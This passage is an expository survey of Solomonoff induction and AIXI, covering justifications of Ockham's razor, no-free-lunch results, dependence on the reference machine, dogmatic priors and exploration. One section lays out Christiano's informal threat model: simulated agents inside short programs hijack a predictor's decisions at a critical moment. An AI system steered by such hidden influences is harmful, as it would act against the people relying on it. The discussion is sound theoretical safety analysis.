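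An agent relies on these weights before the exception occurs. The agent's value always lies between 0 and 1, so it will give up at most about a trillionth of a unit of value to protect itself against this exception, even one that would end all its rewards. The agent is more cautious if many similar exceptions are possible, because their weights add up. But in a world full of exceptions that have little in common, it will repeatedly expect simple regularities to continue and be surprised.

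### Whether the theory justifies Ockham's razor

Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Some writers on Solomonoff's theory suggest that his convergence theorem justifies it. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs their argument as follows: Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity, and they are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable.

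Another definition of M shows the preference for simplicity most clearly. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when fair coin tosses supply its program. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so strings with short programs are more probable.

Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2013 that this definition, applied to all universal machines, yields exactly the Bayesian mixtures over lower semicomputable semimeasures whose weights a program can approximate from below. Preferring simplicity in this sense therefore just means assuming that the true law is one of these semimeasures. In the second step, "essentially every case" means every case in which that assumption is true. As Sterkenburg points out, the argument shows only that predictors that make the assumption are reliable when it is true.

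The same is true of a Bayesian learner with any countable class of hypotheses, because dominance requires only some positive weight on the true law. A learner could reverse the order of the weights on the billion simplest laws and still converge to whichever of them is true.

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter adds that the coin needn't be fair. If it lands heads 90 percent of the time, a program of twenty heads has probability 0.12, and a program of three tails has probability 0.001. A longer program can then be more probable than a shorter one, but the definition still yields the same class of predictors, provided the machines are chosen to suit the coin.

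Defending the preference with a broader notion of simplicity would make the preference empty, because every computable predictor corresponds to some code that gives short descriptions to the data it assigns high probability. The advice to prefer simplicity therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses the code.

A preference for short programs improves the error bound only for laws that have short programs. Defending Ockham's razor this way therefore requires a reason to expect the world to be simple.

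### A world run by a random program

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives the preference for simplicity from what it calls the minimal assumption that our world is computed. Since we don't know which program computes it, we treat the program as a random string of bits fed into a universal machine. If a law has a 50-bit description, a random program begins with that description with probability 2^(−50), and shorter descriptions are more likely.

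If a program made of random bits generates the world's history, and 50 bits are enough to print zeros forever, then a history of all zeros has a probability of at least 2^(−50), and after a thousand zeros another zero is almost certain. If every history were equally likely, a thousand zeros in a row would have a probability of 2^(−1,000), and after seeing them we would still expect a 1 with probability one half.

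The post's weights differ slightly from Solomonoff's because they add up all the programs for a law instead of counting only the shortest. Suppose every description of a law must include 100 bits specifying an arbitrary choice that makes no difference to the law, such as a coordinate system. There are then 2^100 equally good programs, so their combined weight is as large as if the choice took no bits.

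However, the argument also assumes that all programs of the same length are equally likely, which doesn't follow from a program running the world. Someone who assumed that the 90 percent coin had produced the program would get different weights on the same machine. It is also unclear why our ignorance should make us treat all programs alike but not all histories, when the two choices lead to opposite conclusions about whether we can learn. The post correctly notes that M's predictions would eventually be right even if an adversary had chosen the program, but this follows from dominance, so it doesn't support the assumption that the program was chosen at random.

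### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, Oliver Schulte and Konstantin Genin defend Ockham's razor without assuming that the world is simple. They argue that a learner who prefers simple hypotheses reaches the truth with fewer changes of mind. Kelly compares this to taking a highway instead of back roads, which lead to the same town but have more turns. A fixed belief that the world is simple might happen to be right, but it would be unreliable because it would stay the same even if the world were complex.

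This defense defines simplicity by what observations could establish, without mentioning programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure for ranking hypotheses this way. The procedure first finds every hypothesis that would be the only one left after some finite series of observations, gives these rank 0 and removes them. It then repeats this step on the remaining hypotheses to find those of rank 1, and so on. Hypotheses with a higher rank are simpler.

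Suppose a learner knows that a series of emeralds starts out green and changes color at most twice. Observations can establish any hypothesis with two changes, because no further change is possible. These hypotheses get rank 0. Once they are set aside, observing one change singles out a hypothesis with one change, so those get rank 1. "Green forever" gets rank 2 and is the simplest. A learner who never predicts a change before seeing it revises its answer at most twice. A learner who starts by predicting a change may have to revise three times, first because the emeralds stay green and then after each of two real changes.

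The general theorem applies whenever the procedure eventually removes every hypothesis. A reliable method then minimizes its maximum number of revisions if and only if it follows two rules. It outputs a hypothesis only if that hypothesis is the uniquely simplest one that fits the data, and it drops that hypothesis only when the data refute it.

In one application, the learner looks for conservation laws that explain which reactions among elementary particles never occur. The method that needs the fewest revisions rules out as many unobserved reactions as it can. With n known particles, it revises its laws at most n times. On the available data, its laws make the same predictions as the Standard Model's conservation laws for charge and for the particle families.

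Noisy data never strictly refute a hypothesis about probabilities, so the defense needs adjusting for statistics. Kelly and Genin, in *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference*, propose calling a hypothesis refutable if some test rejects it with a guaranteed low chance of error. The hypothesis that an average is exactly zero is then refutable, but no test can verify it, because an average very close to zero produces almost the same data. They report that Ockham's razor is still necessary for what they call the "straightest possible" convergence to the truth.

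This defense does not justify the preference for short programs in M's weights. Suppose the hypotheses are all the computable streams of bits. Any finite string has infinitely many computable continuations, so observations never single out one hypothesis. The procedure therefore can't remove even the first hypothesis, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Minimizing the number of revisions may also be the wrong goal for an agent. An agent that changes its mind five times without harm does better than one that changes it once, after a damaging mistake. The theorem leaves out the harm that acting on a false answer would cause.

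### Green, grue and language

Nelson Goodman's riddle poses a further problem for any preference for simplicity. In the riddle, "grue" means green before time t and blue from then on, and "bleen" means the reverse. To English speakers, "all emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are green until t and then blue". But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would describe green emeralds as grue until t and then bleen, and would consider "all emeralds are grue" the simpler hypothesis.

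Program length depends on this difference, since a machine can give either pair of words the shorter codes. The earlier mind-change argument against guessing "grue" after seeing only green emeralds depends only on which streams of emeralds are possible and when they diverge, and translating a hypothesis into other words changes neither. Speakers of both languages should therefore choose the same method, though they will describe it differently.

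However, the defense depends on which streams the learner considers possible. Schulte points out that in some versions of the riddle, the same reasoning favors "grue" after a sample of green emeralds. For example, suppose a learner is certain that the first 99 emeralds are green and that the rest are either all blue, or blue for a while and then green for good. The blue period may have length zero, so all the emeralds may be green.

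A learner that starts with "all grue(100)" changes its mind at most once, when the first green emerald appears after the 99th. A learner that starts with "all green" may have to switch to "all grue(100)" after a long run of blue emeralds, and then switch again when the green ones return. Minimizing revisions now means predicting blue. The theory gives no reason to reject this presupposition, though most people would reject it as bizarre.

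Genin and Kelly also studied a more modest goal: never abandoning a true hypothesis for a false one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this goal doesn't rule out guessing "grue". If the emeralds stay green, a learner can predict that they will turn blue on some date, replace each failed prediction with a later date, and eventually adopt "all green" for good, without ever abandoning a truth. The case for "green" therefore depends on counting a switch between two falsehoods against the learner.

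The goal does favor "all ravens are black" after a sample of black ravens. A reliable learner who answers "some raven is not black" must give up that answer after seeing enough black ravens. If a white one then appears, the learner has abandoned a true answer and must return to it.

### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems show that no learner does better than the rest unless it makes assumptions about the world. In the simplest version, a learner sees 1,000 bits and guesses the next one. Only two strings of 1,001 bits begin with those 1,000 bits, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If every string counts equally, every rule for guessing the last bit is right half the time, whether it picks the bit M favors or the opposite.

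Counting every string equally is itself a strong assumption about the world. It means assuming that a fair coin generates the data, so the past carries no information about the future. There are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of a million bits can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. Someone who counts this way is nearly certain, before seeing any data, that the world has almost no pattern.

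In a 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg concludes that every computable learning method needs restrictive assumptions, and recommends examining those assumptions instead of trying to approximate a universal method. Sterkenburg also notes that the theorems depend on what counts as success, and that a weak enough standard may require no assumptions. One such standard is to lose at most a constant more than any given computable forecaster, and M meets it on every stream.

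*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) considers learners who predict an infinite stream of bits. Without assigning probabilities to the streams, it proves that failure is "incomparably more common" than success whatever method a learner uses, and that there is no best method that succeeds on every stream where any other method does.

A simple case shows why success is so rare. Suppose a method predicts the next bit at each step, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Each finite string has only one continuation on which the method makes no further mistakes, the one where every bit matches its prediction. Since there are countably many finite strings, the method succeeds on only countably many of the uncountably many streams.

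A method can succeed on uncountably many streams under a more lenient standard, which requires only that its share of correct guesses approach 100 percent. Those streams are still negligible in the topological sense, because any finite string can continue in a way that makes the method guess wrong until the share falls below one half, and this can happen again and again.

One can object that this way of counting is also a choice. With probability 1, a fair coin produces a stream in which the share of ones approaches one half. Topologically, though, such streams are negligible, and in a typical stream the share never settles. This is because any finite string can continue with enough ones to push the share above 90 percent, then with enough zeros to push it below 10 percent, and so on forever.

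Hanti Lin's defense of generalizing from black ravens, described earlier, uses the same notion of size to support induction. The topological result shows that nothing observed so far rules out future failure, but not that failure is likely. Calculating the probability of failure requires a probability distribution over streams, and M's weights and the fair coin give very different results.

### Programs that contain reasoners

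Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that preferring short programs could be dangerous. Among the simplest programs that fit a learner's data, there may be some that contain reasoning agents with aims of their own. The argument is informal and has five steps:

1. M weights programs by length and ignores how long they run, so a very short program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes.
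3. Some of its members realize that learners elsewhere use M to make important decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
4. They make an easily described part of their universe display the same data that such a learner sees. A program that simulates their universe and outputs this part predicts the learner's data correctly, so it keeps its weight.
5. At a critical moment, they display something else to change what the learner does.

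For this to matter, the program must have at least a substantial fraction of the weight of the true hypothesis, which describes the learner's own world and where in it the data appear. Suppose the true hypothesis needs 1,000 bits for the physics and 200 for the location. The rival program might need 1,000 bits for its own physics and 50 to locate the display. If its inhabitants divide their efforts among 2^100 learners whose decisions matter, the hypothesis for any one learner effectively needs another 100 bits, for a total of 1,150. The rival then starts with 2^50 times the weight of the true hypothesis. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The rival gains its advantage because its inhabitants concentrate on important learners, whereas the true hypothesis has to specify the data's location among all possible locations.

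Nobody has proved that such programs would have this much weight. Simulating a second universe makes a hypothesis more complex unless the inhabitants' choices save enough bits to compensate. Different groups would also want to intervene at different moments and in different directions, so their effects might largely cancel out. Each time the data continue normally, every program that predicted an intervention at that step loses weight. A real predictor has limited computing power, so it probably couldn't run these simulations. Their inhabitants would also have to anticipate exactly how it approximates M.

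Dominance also limits the damage to forecasts. If the true law is deterministic and takes 1,200 bits to specify, a learner who always guesses the bit M favors makes at most 1,200 mistakes, whatever the rival programs predict. This limits the harm to a forecaster, but a single mistake could permanently harm an agent if someone else has chosen when it happens.

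## The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so the preference for simple worlds is undefined until someone chooses a reference machine. For predictors, a theorem limits how much this choice can matter. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such limit holds for AIXI.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

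One universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a compiler, a program that translates between the two. Suppose machine V needs a compiler of c bits to run the programs of machine U. Any program for U then becomes a program for V that is c bits longer, so for every object x

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

By the invariance theorem, the shortest program for a string x on machine V is at most c bits longer than the shortest on machine U, where c depends on the two machines but not on x. A learner who always guesses the bit favored by the universal mixture M makes at most K(μ) mistakes on a deterministic law μ, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. Moving from U to V therefore raises this limit by at most c. If the compiler that lets V run U's programs is 10,000 bits long, the limit rises by at most 10,000 mistakes, however long the stream.

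Nothing in the theorem keeps c small. Suppose V copies its program to its output bit by bit, unless the program begins with a certain password of a million random bits, the first of which is 1. After the password, V runs the rest of the program on U. V is universal because any program for U works on V with the password added to the front. But if the data stream is all zeros, a mixture based on V gives the next zero a probability of about one half for about a million steps, since nearly all its weight is on programs that V copies, whose bits are like coin tosses. The probability then quickly rises to nearly 1. At one observation per second, this delay is less than twelve days, but with a password of three billion bits it would be about 95 years.

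Translating programs from one reference machine to another can add far more bits in one direction than in the other. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) describes a machine that prints a fixed string of a million random bits when its program is 0, and runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine when the program begins with 1. The string's probability is about 2^(−1,000,000) under the ordinary machine and more than one half under this one. The ordinary machine would need about a million bits to imitate this machine, but every ordinary program becomes only one bit longer on it. A predictor that uses this machine therefore loses at most one bit more than a predictor that uses the ordinary one.

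### Random sequences on which every mixture fails

One mixture might still be preferable to the others if it had a useful property that they lacked. One candidate was convergence on every random sequence, meaning every sequence that passes all computable tests. Hutter and Muchnik's mixture lacks this property even for fair coin tosses, but other mixtures might have had it. In *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence of coin tosses.

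The sequence depends on the mixture M. Its nth bit is 0 if M gives the string so far, followed by a 0, a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M's probability for the first n bits then never exceeds 2^(−n), the fair coin's probability. This holds by definition when the nth bit is 0. When it is 1, M gives the string ending in 0 more than 2^(−n). The two possible continuations share at most 2^(−(n−1)), so less than 2^(−n) remains for the string ending in 1. By a theorem of Leonid Levin, a sequence is random for a law exactly when M never gives its beginnings more than a constant times the probability that the law gives them, so this sequence counts as random for the fair coin.

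A program can approximate M from below, so it can eventually confirm that a bit of this sequence is 1, but never that a bit is 0. One hypothesis in the mixture copies M's probabilities, except that it gives a 1 no probability until the program has confirmed it. It gives every beginning of the actual sequence the same probability as M does, so its weight never changes. Wherever the sequence has a 0, this hypothesis leaves the probability of a 1 unassigned. M's forecasts for 0 and 1 therefore keep adding up to less than one by at least a fixed amount, so they can't both approach one half. Lattimore and Hutter also give a harder proof that M's forecast for the bit that actually comes does not settle at one half.

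The master's thesis *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends these results from the fair coin to every computable law that always keeps the probability of the next bit between some ε and 1 − ε, such as the law of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. Saarinen proves the claim about every mixture for the two forecasts taken together, but not for the forecast of the bit that actually comes next. The results can't hold for all computable laws, because a deterministic law has only one random sequence, the one it generates, and every universal mixture learns it.

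These failures matter little for actual forecasting. The sequences have probability zero, and Saarinen describes them as adversarial because they are defined using M's own forecasts. The sequences also pass only computable tests. Lattimore and Hutter report that every universal mixture converges on sequences that pass even the tests available to a computer with a halting oracle. Hutter and Muchnik built a predictor that converges on all random sequences, but it is not universal, and its speed of convergence is unknown. So convergence on all random sequences gives no reason to prefer one universal mixture to another.

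### A machine that scrambles the actions

Leike and Hutter's first bad machine is for an agent with a lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The machine treats the first m bits of each program as a key. At every step where the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action. It runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine, which receives the altered actions.

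All 2^m keys have the same length and therefore the same weight. Whatever the agent does, the altered actions are equally likely to be any of the 2^m possible series. The mixture's probability for a series of percepts is then an average over all these series, so it doesn't depend on the agent's choices. Every policy has the same value and is therefore optimal, so the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior.

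Experience doesn't help this agent. Suppose it presses the right-hand button a hundred times and receives a reward each time. These rewards are evidence about the first hundred bits of the key, but the next bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. As far as the agent can tell, the left-hand button is just as likely to give a reward next time.

A predictor would not be affected in the same way. If the percepts don't depend on the actions, all 2^m scrambled copies of a program produce the same percepts, and their weights add up to the original program's weight.

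The indifference prior is easy to dismiss as artificial. For a lifetime of a million steps, its reference machine has no programs of a million bits or fewer. The machine is also tailored to one lifetime length, so the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

### A machine that makes an agent obey

The second construction needs a much less extreme machine. Choose any computable policy π, however bad, and a small number ε. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. A program can compute π and approximate ξ from below, so ν is one of the environments in AIXI's class. The new mixture is

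ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

It gives positive weight to everything that ξ does, so it is also universal. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

Bayes' rule shifts weight between two hypotheses only if they give different probabilities to what happens. ν and ξ give the same probability to every percept while the agent follows π, so the odds of ν to ξ stay at 1 to ε. If ε is 0.001, ν starts with a weight of about 0.999 and still has it after a million steps of following π.

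If the agent keeps following π, its expected reward is also the same in both parts of the mixture: V(π, ξ, h), the value under the ordinary mixture. A deviation is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in the new mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε), slightly less than 0.001. Following π is the only optimal choice as long as its value under the ordinary mixture is more than 0.001 out of a possible 1.

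In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake, and π gets every third bit right. Suppose the data stream is all zeros and π repeats the answers 1, 1, 0. It earns an average of 1/3 per step, while random guessing would earn 1/2 and always answering 0 would earn 1. Both the ordinary mixture and the dogmatic one soon predict zeros with near certainty. If π's value stays above 0.001 from the start, the agent still answers 1 two times out of three, because it assigns a probability of about 99.9 percent to losing all future reward if it departs from π.

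A single reward after a deviation would refute ν, but the agent never deviates. The agent with two levers in the first section also failed to try something better, but it was uncertain about the other lever, whereas this agent is almost certain of something false. All its data are consistent with that false belief.

An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes the dogma in this example. When π prescribes answering 1 to a stream of zeros, following π earns almost nothing, so the agent risks almost nothing by answering 0. The reward it then receives refutes ν.

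The invariance theorem does not indicate any of this. The bad machine needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, which is 10 bits for ε = 0.001, so a predictor would make at most about ten more mistakes. The example still works with ε = 1/4, where the machine needs only two extra bits. A deviation is then worth at most 0.2, which is less than the roughly 1/3 that the agent expects from π once it has learned that the stream is all zeros.

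A dogmatic prior can also keep an agent pulling any lever or going around any loop that yields some reward. It has the same effect on other Bayesian agents, provided their environments react to what they do. However, Leike and Hutter note that an agent eventually does as well as possible if every hypothesis lets it get from any state to any other and it looks further and further ahead over time, because no hypothesis can then include permanent punishment.

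Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start earning rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior. Its actions may then never produce the evidence that would correct the prior. Adding a separate exploration rule can help.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI has the top Legg–Hutter score, its average performance under the universal weights, if the same machine defines both the agent and the score. Leike and Hutter show what can happen if the machines differ:

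- For any machine that defines the score, there is another machine on which AIXI scores as close to the minimum as one likes. The dogmatic prior makes it imitate a very bad computable policy.
- For any AIXI, there is a machine that defines a score on which it does terribly. Let an environment give a reward of 0 forever after the first action that this AIXI takes, and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment has 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and other policies score at least 0.999.
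- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which its score is almost the highest possible.

Even with a fixed machine, a policy can score highly without any general ability. A computable policy can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for every history up to some length. If γ is 0.99, a table that covers the first 459 steps brings the score to within about 0.01 of AIXI's. With only two possible percepts, the table would have more than 10^138 entries.

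Genewein and colleagues write that Solomonoff's prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. Those principles support halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. They don't determine the reference machine used to define that length, and the results above depend on that choice.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for any reference machine, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

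To see why, suppose some rival policy beats a policy π in this sense. The two policies must choose different actions after some history that both could produce. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment has only finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. The same argument shows that AIXI and a policy of never doing anything are both Pareto optimal.

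Meulemans and colleagues also list self-optimization among the results for Bayesian agents. If some policy's value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class, then the Bayesian agent's value does too. But no policy can do this in all computable environments, as the example of the two doors showed.

### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter agree that their bad machines are unnatural and hope the examples will help others define a natural one. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) had already called this the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest.

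One could use an existing programming language as the reference machine. Environments that punish every departure from some policy have programs in that language too, and their weights also stay fixed relative to ξ while the agent follows that policy. But those programs might be hundreds or thousands of bits long, which would make their weights tiny. Programs of about the same length would describe environments that reward the same departures, so the effects might largely cancel. Intuitively, an ordinary language therefore seems safe, but this argument is not a proof.

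A symmetric machine would make some of this cancellation exact. Under one definition, a machine is symmetric if it gives every environment the same weight as a copy in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. An agent that acts at random then scores 1/2, apart from any missing probability. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry conditions on the Legg–Hutter score as candidates for an inherently desirable property of a machine, but acknowledges that such properties are "elusive".

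Symmetry would weaken the dogmatic prior without removing it. Suppose π does not depend on rewards and ξ is symmetric. The reversed copy of ν then matches ξ while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 1 forever after a deviation. The two copies have equal weight, so a deviation is worth about 1/2. The agent that gets every third bit right would therefore deviate and discover its mistake. But an agent whose policy earns 0.6 would keep following it, even if another policy would earn 1.

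Another proposal, which Leike and Hutter trace to Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, is to accept a machine only if it and a given reference machine can each imitate the other with a short compiler. The table applies this test to the three machines from the literature. Its last column leaves out a constant that depends on the ordinary machine.

| Machine | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | Bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate it |
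|---|---|---|
| Müller's machine with one favored string | 1 | About a million |
| Scrambled actions, lifetime of a million steps | A million | A few dozen at most |
| Dogmatic prior with ε = 0.001 | 10 | Enough to specify π and ε |

The test excludes the first two machines, but the dogmatic one passes if π is simple, like "answer 1, 1, 0" or "do nothing". A limit of fewer than two bits would exclude the version with ε = 1/4, but no practical programming languages are that similar to each other. As Leike and Hutter point out, the test also requires choosing a reference machine first, so it doesn't solve the problem of how to choose one.

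### Müller's search for a neutral measure

Müller tried averaging over all machines so that he wouldn't have to choose one. He needed a natural probability for each machine, and his idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. For example, the machine with the favored string can imitate an ordinary machine after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine must read about a million bits to imitate it.

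One could assign probabilities to universal machines by using a random walk among them. After a machine reads a bit, it behaves from then on like some machine, possibly a different one, which depends on whether the bit was 0 or 1. At each step, a coin toss decides which bit to feed in, unless only one bit leads to a universal machine, in which case that bit is used. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares could serve as the probabilities, and machines that are hard to imitate would get small ones.

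Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. He constructed an infinite chain of universal machines in which the ith machine reads i bits. If all of them are 0, it turns into an ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. These chances shrink so fast that a walk starting at the first machine has a probability of about 0.29 of moving along the chain forever. In the long run, the walk's share of time at any particular machine is zero.

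His second argument is more general. Suppose a computable renaming gives each string its own new name, and we apply it to the output of every machine. The machines still imitate each other just as they did before, so a measure based only on imitation must give a string and its new name the same probability. But different renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others. These would all need the same probability, which is possible only if it is zero, and then the probabilities can't add up to one.

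Müller found restricted sets of machines for which the walk does have stable shares. However, renaming the outputs turns each such set into another that works equally well, so someone still has to choose between them. He illustrates this with a box of gas. A physicist can describe its state by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, in various data formats, and no choice is privileged. He concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on a machine must fail for the same reason.

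The argument resembles Goodman's riddle, in which translating "green" into "grue" changes which hypothesis looks simple. The argument rules out any measure that treats all computable renamings alike. One could still prefer some encodings to others, but the justification would have to come from something other than how machines simulate each other.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that an agent's performance depends on both its software and whatever interprets that software, so a claim about the software alone is subjective. Because of this machine dependence, the paper proposes an alternative formulation of intelligent behavior meant to allow objective claims.

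### The prior as the designer's knowledge

If no machine is neutral, a designer could use the choice to give the agent knowledge. For example, someone building a driving agent could choose a machine on which the laws of traffic have short programs. The agent would then need less experience to learn them, so its dependence on the machine would be an advantage.

A defender of this view has to say whose beliefs should be used to judge the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that a prior a designer gives to an agent is one of the agent's components, so it makes little sense to evaluate the agent relative to that prior. The evaluation should instead use the beliefs of the designer or a third party. AIXI's top score is relative to its own prior. Leike and Hutter show that with a finite lifetime, any policy is uniquely optimal, on the histories it can produce, for some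 universal prior. A designer therefore can't judge whether an agent is any good by whether it is optimal under its own prior.

Leike suggests treating AIXI as an abstract description of what a strong agent does, not as a prescription for building one. His thesis describes intelligence as learning plus acting. With unlimited computation, he thinks Solomonoff's theory solves learning, but how to act optimally remains an open question. A descriptive model doesn't require anyone to build an agent on a particular machine, but its predictions about behavior still depend on the machine.

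An agent's designer can put so much into the prior that they in effect write the policy and leave the agent little to decide. For example, a dogmatic prior could make the agent follow the best policy known so far and ignore better ones until it expected the known policy to earn almost nothing.

Strong prior beliefs can also keep an agent safe. Suppose a designer is almost certain that opening a valve would destroy a plant, and builds this belief into the agent. If the belief is true, it prevents a disaster that the agent could not have learned from, but if it is false, the agent may never get the benefits of opening the valve. As long as the valve stays shut, the agent's observations can be the same whether the belief is true or false.

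## Exploration and the assumption that mistakes can be undone

To find out what opening a valve does, an agent has to open it. As the example of the two levers showed, an agent like AIXI may permanently stop exploring while it is still wrong about actions it hasn't tried. Researchers have designed agents that explore more and eventually do as well as possible from their current situation, but after an irreversible mistake, even the best possible outcome may be poor.

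*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 0 before some step i and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second button never gives a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, trying the second button once at step 0 is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores.

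Suppose the agent tries the button again at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out the possibility that the button started giving rewards at or before step 100, and raises the probability that it never will to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.456, so the agent never tries the button again. By the same calculation, a failed try at any step from 9 onward ends exploration, so the agent tries the button at most ten times. If the button starts giving rewards after the last try, the agent forgoes 1/2 at every step from then on.

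### Two standards of eventual success

Let V*(μ, h) be the highest value that any policy can achieve in environment μ after history h. The agent's shortfall is the difference between V*(μ, h) and the value of its own policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for a class of environments:

- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its shortfall goes to zero.
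- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average of its shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero.

If chance is involved, this must happen with probability 1. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and an agent with γ = 0.9 pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its shortfall is at least 0.1 at each of these steps, so it fails the strong standard. It still meets the weak one, because it pulls the bad lever only 20 times in the first million steps.

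Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. In Leike's version of the proof, an agent receives a reward of 1/2 at every step it stays at home. It can also go on an expedition, which gives no reward and eventually leads back home. An expedition that starts at step t lasts until only 1/t of the agent's discounted future remains. With γ = 0.99, an expedition that starts at step 1,000 takes 688 steps.

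If AIXI kept going on expeditions forever, its true value at the start of each one would be at most 1/t, so by on-policy convergence its expected value at these times would approach zero. But the true environment is deterministic and fits everything AIXI has seen, so the environment's weight never falls below its initial value w. Staying home is worth 1/2 in that environment, so the best policy, which AIXI follows, always has an expected value of at least w/2. This is a contradiction, so AIXI eventually stops going on expeditions.

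A second environment is identical until AIXI has stopped exploring, but from then on, leaving home gives a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has the same history there, so it stays home and gets 1/2 less reward than it could at every step. The proof works for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments, so a better reference machine doesn't solve this problem, although it can prevent a dogmatic prior.

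### Exploring forever, but rarely

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop playing "down" many times in a row, because each such run would lower its value by a fixed amount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a run of 29 steps is long enough for the proof.

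We can then build an environment that looks the same to this policy but in which the 29th "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, as does every "down" after that. Always playing "down" has a value of at least 3/4 there. The policy never plays "down" 29 times in a row, so it gets a value of 1/2, and its shortfall never falls below 1/4.

An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) explain in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, it explores infinitely often, but its probability of exploring goes to zero. Because its value is an average over its own random choices, the value it loses by exploring can go to zero too.

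A fixed schedule of this kind is still not enough. If an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent takes it with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These add up to one, so on average the agent takes the opportunity once in its life, and with probability 0.29 it never does.

An agent must also explore for long enough at a time, because some rewards appear only after a long series of apparently bad actions. Each period of exploration has to last for an effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the remaining discount weight. This is a problem if the agent's horizon grows too quickly. With the discount factors γ_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps. If the agent explores for that long, it will have spent half of its steps so far exploring. Lattimore and Hutter proved that with these factors,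 no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard.

Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal for geometric discounting in deterministic computable environments. The agent has a list of environments and usually acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At step k, it has a 1/k probability of starting a burst of about log k random actions. On average, these bursts take up about a hundred of the first million steps.

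### BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds deliberate exploration to AIXI. At each decision, it calculates the most information it could expect to gain from any policy over the next effective horizon. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's old weights from its new ones. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would and checks again.

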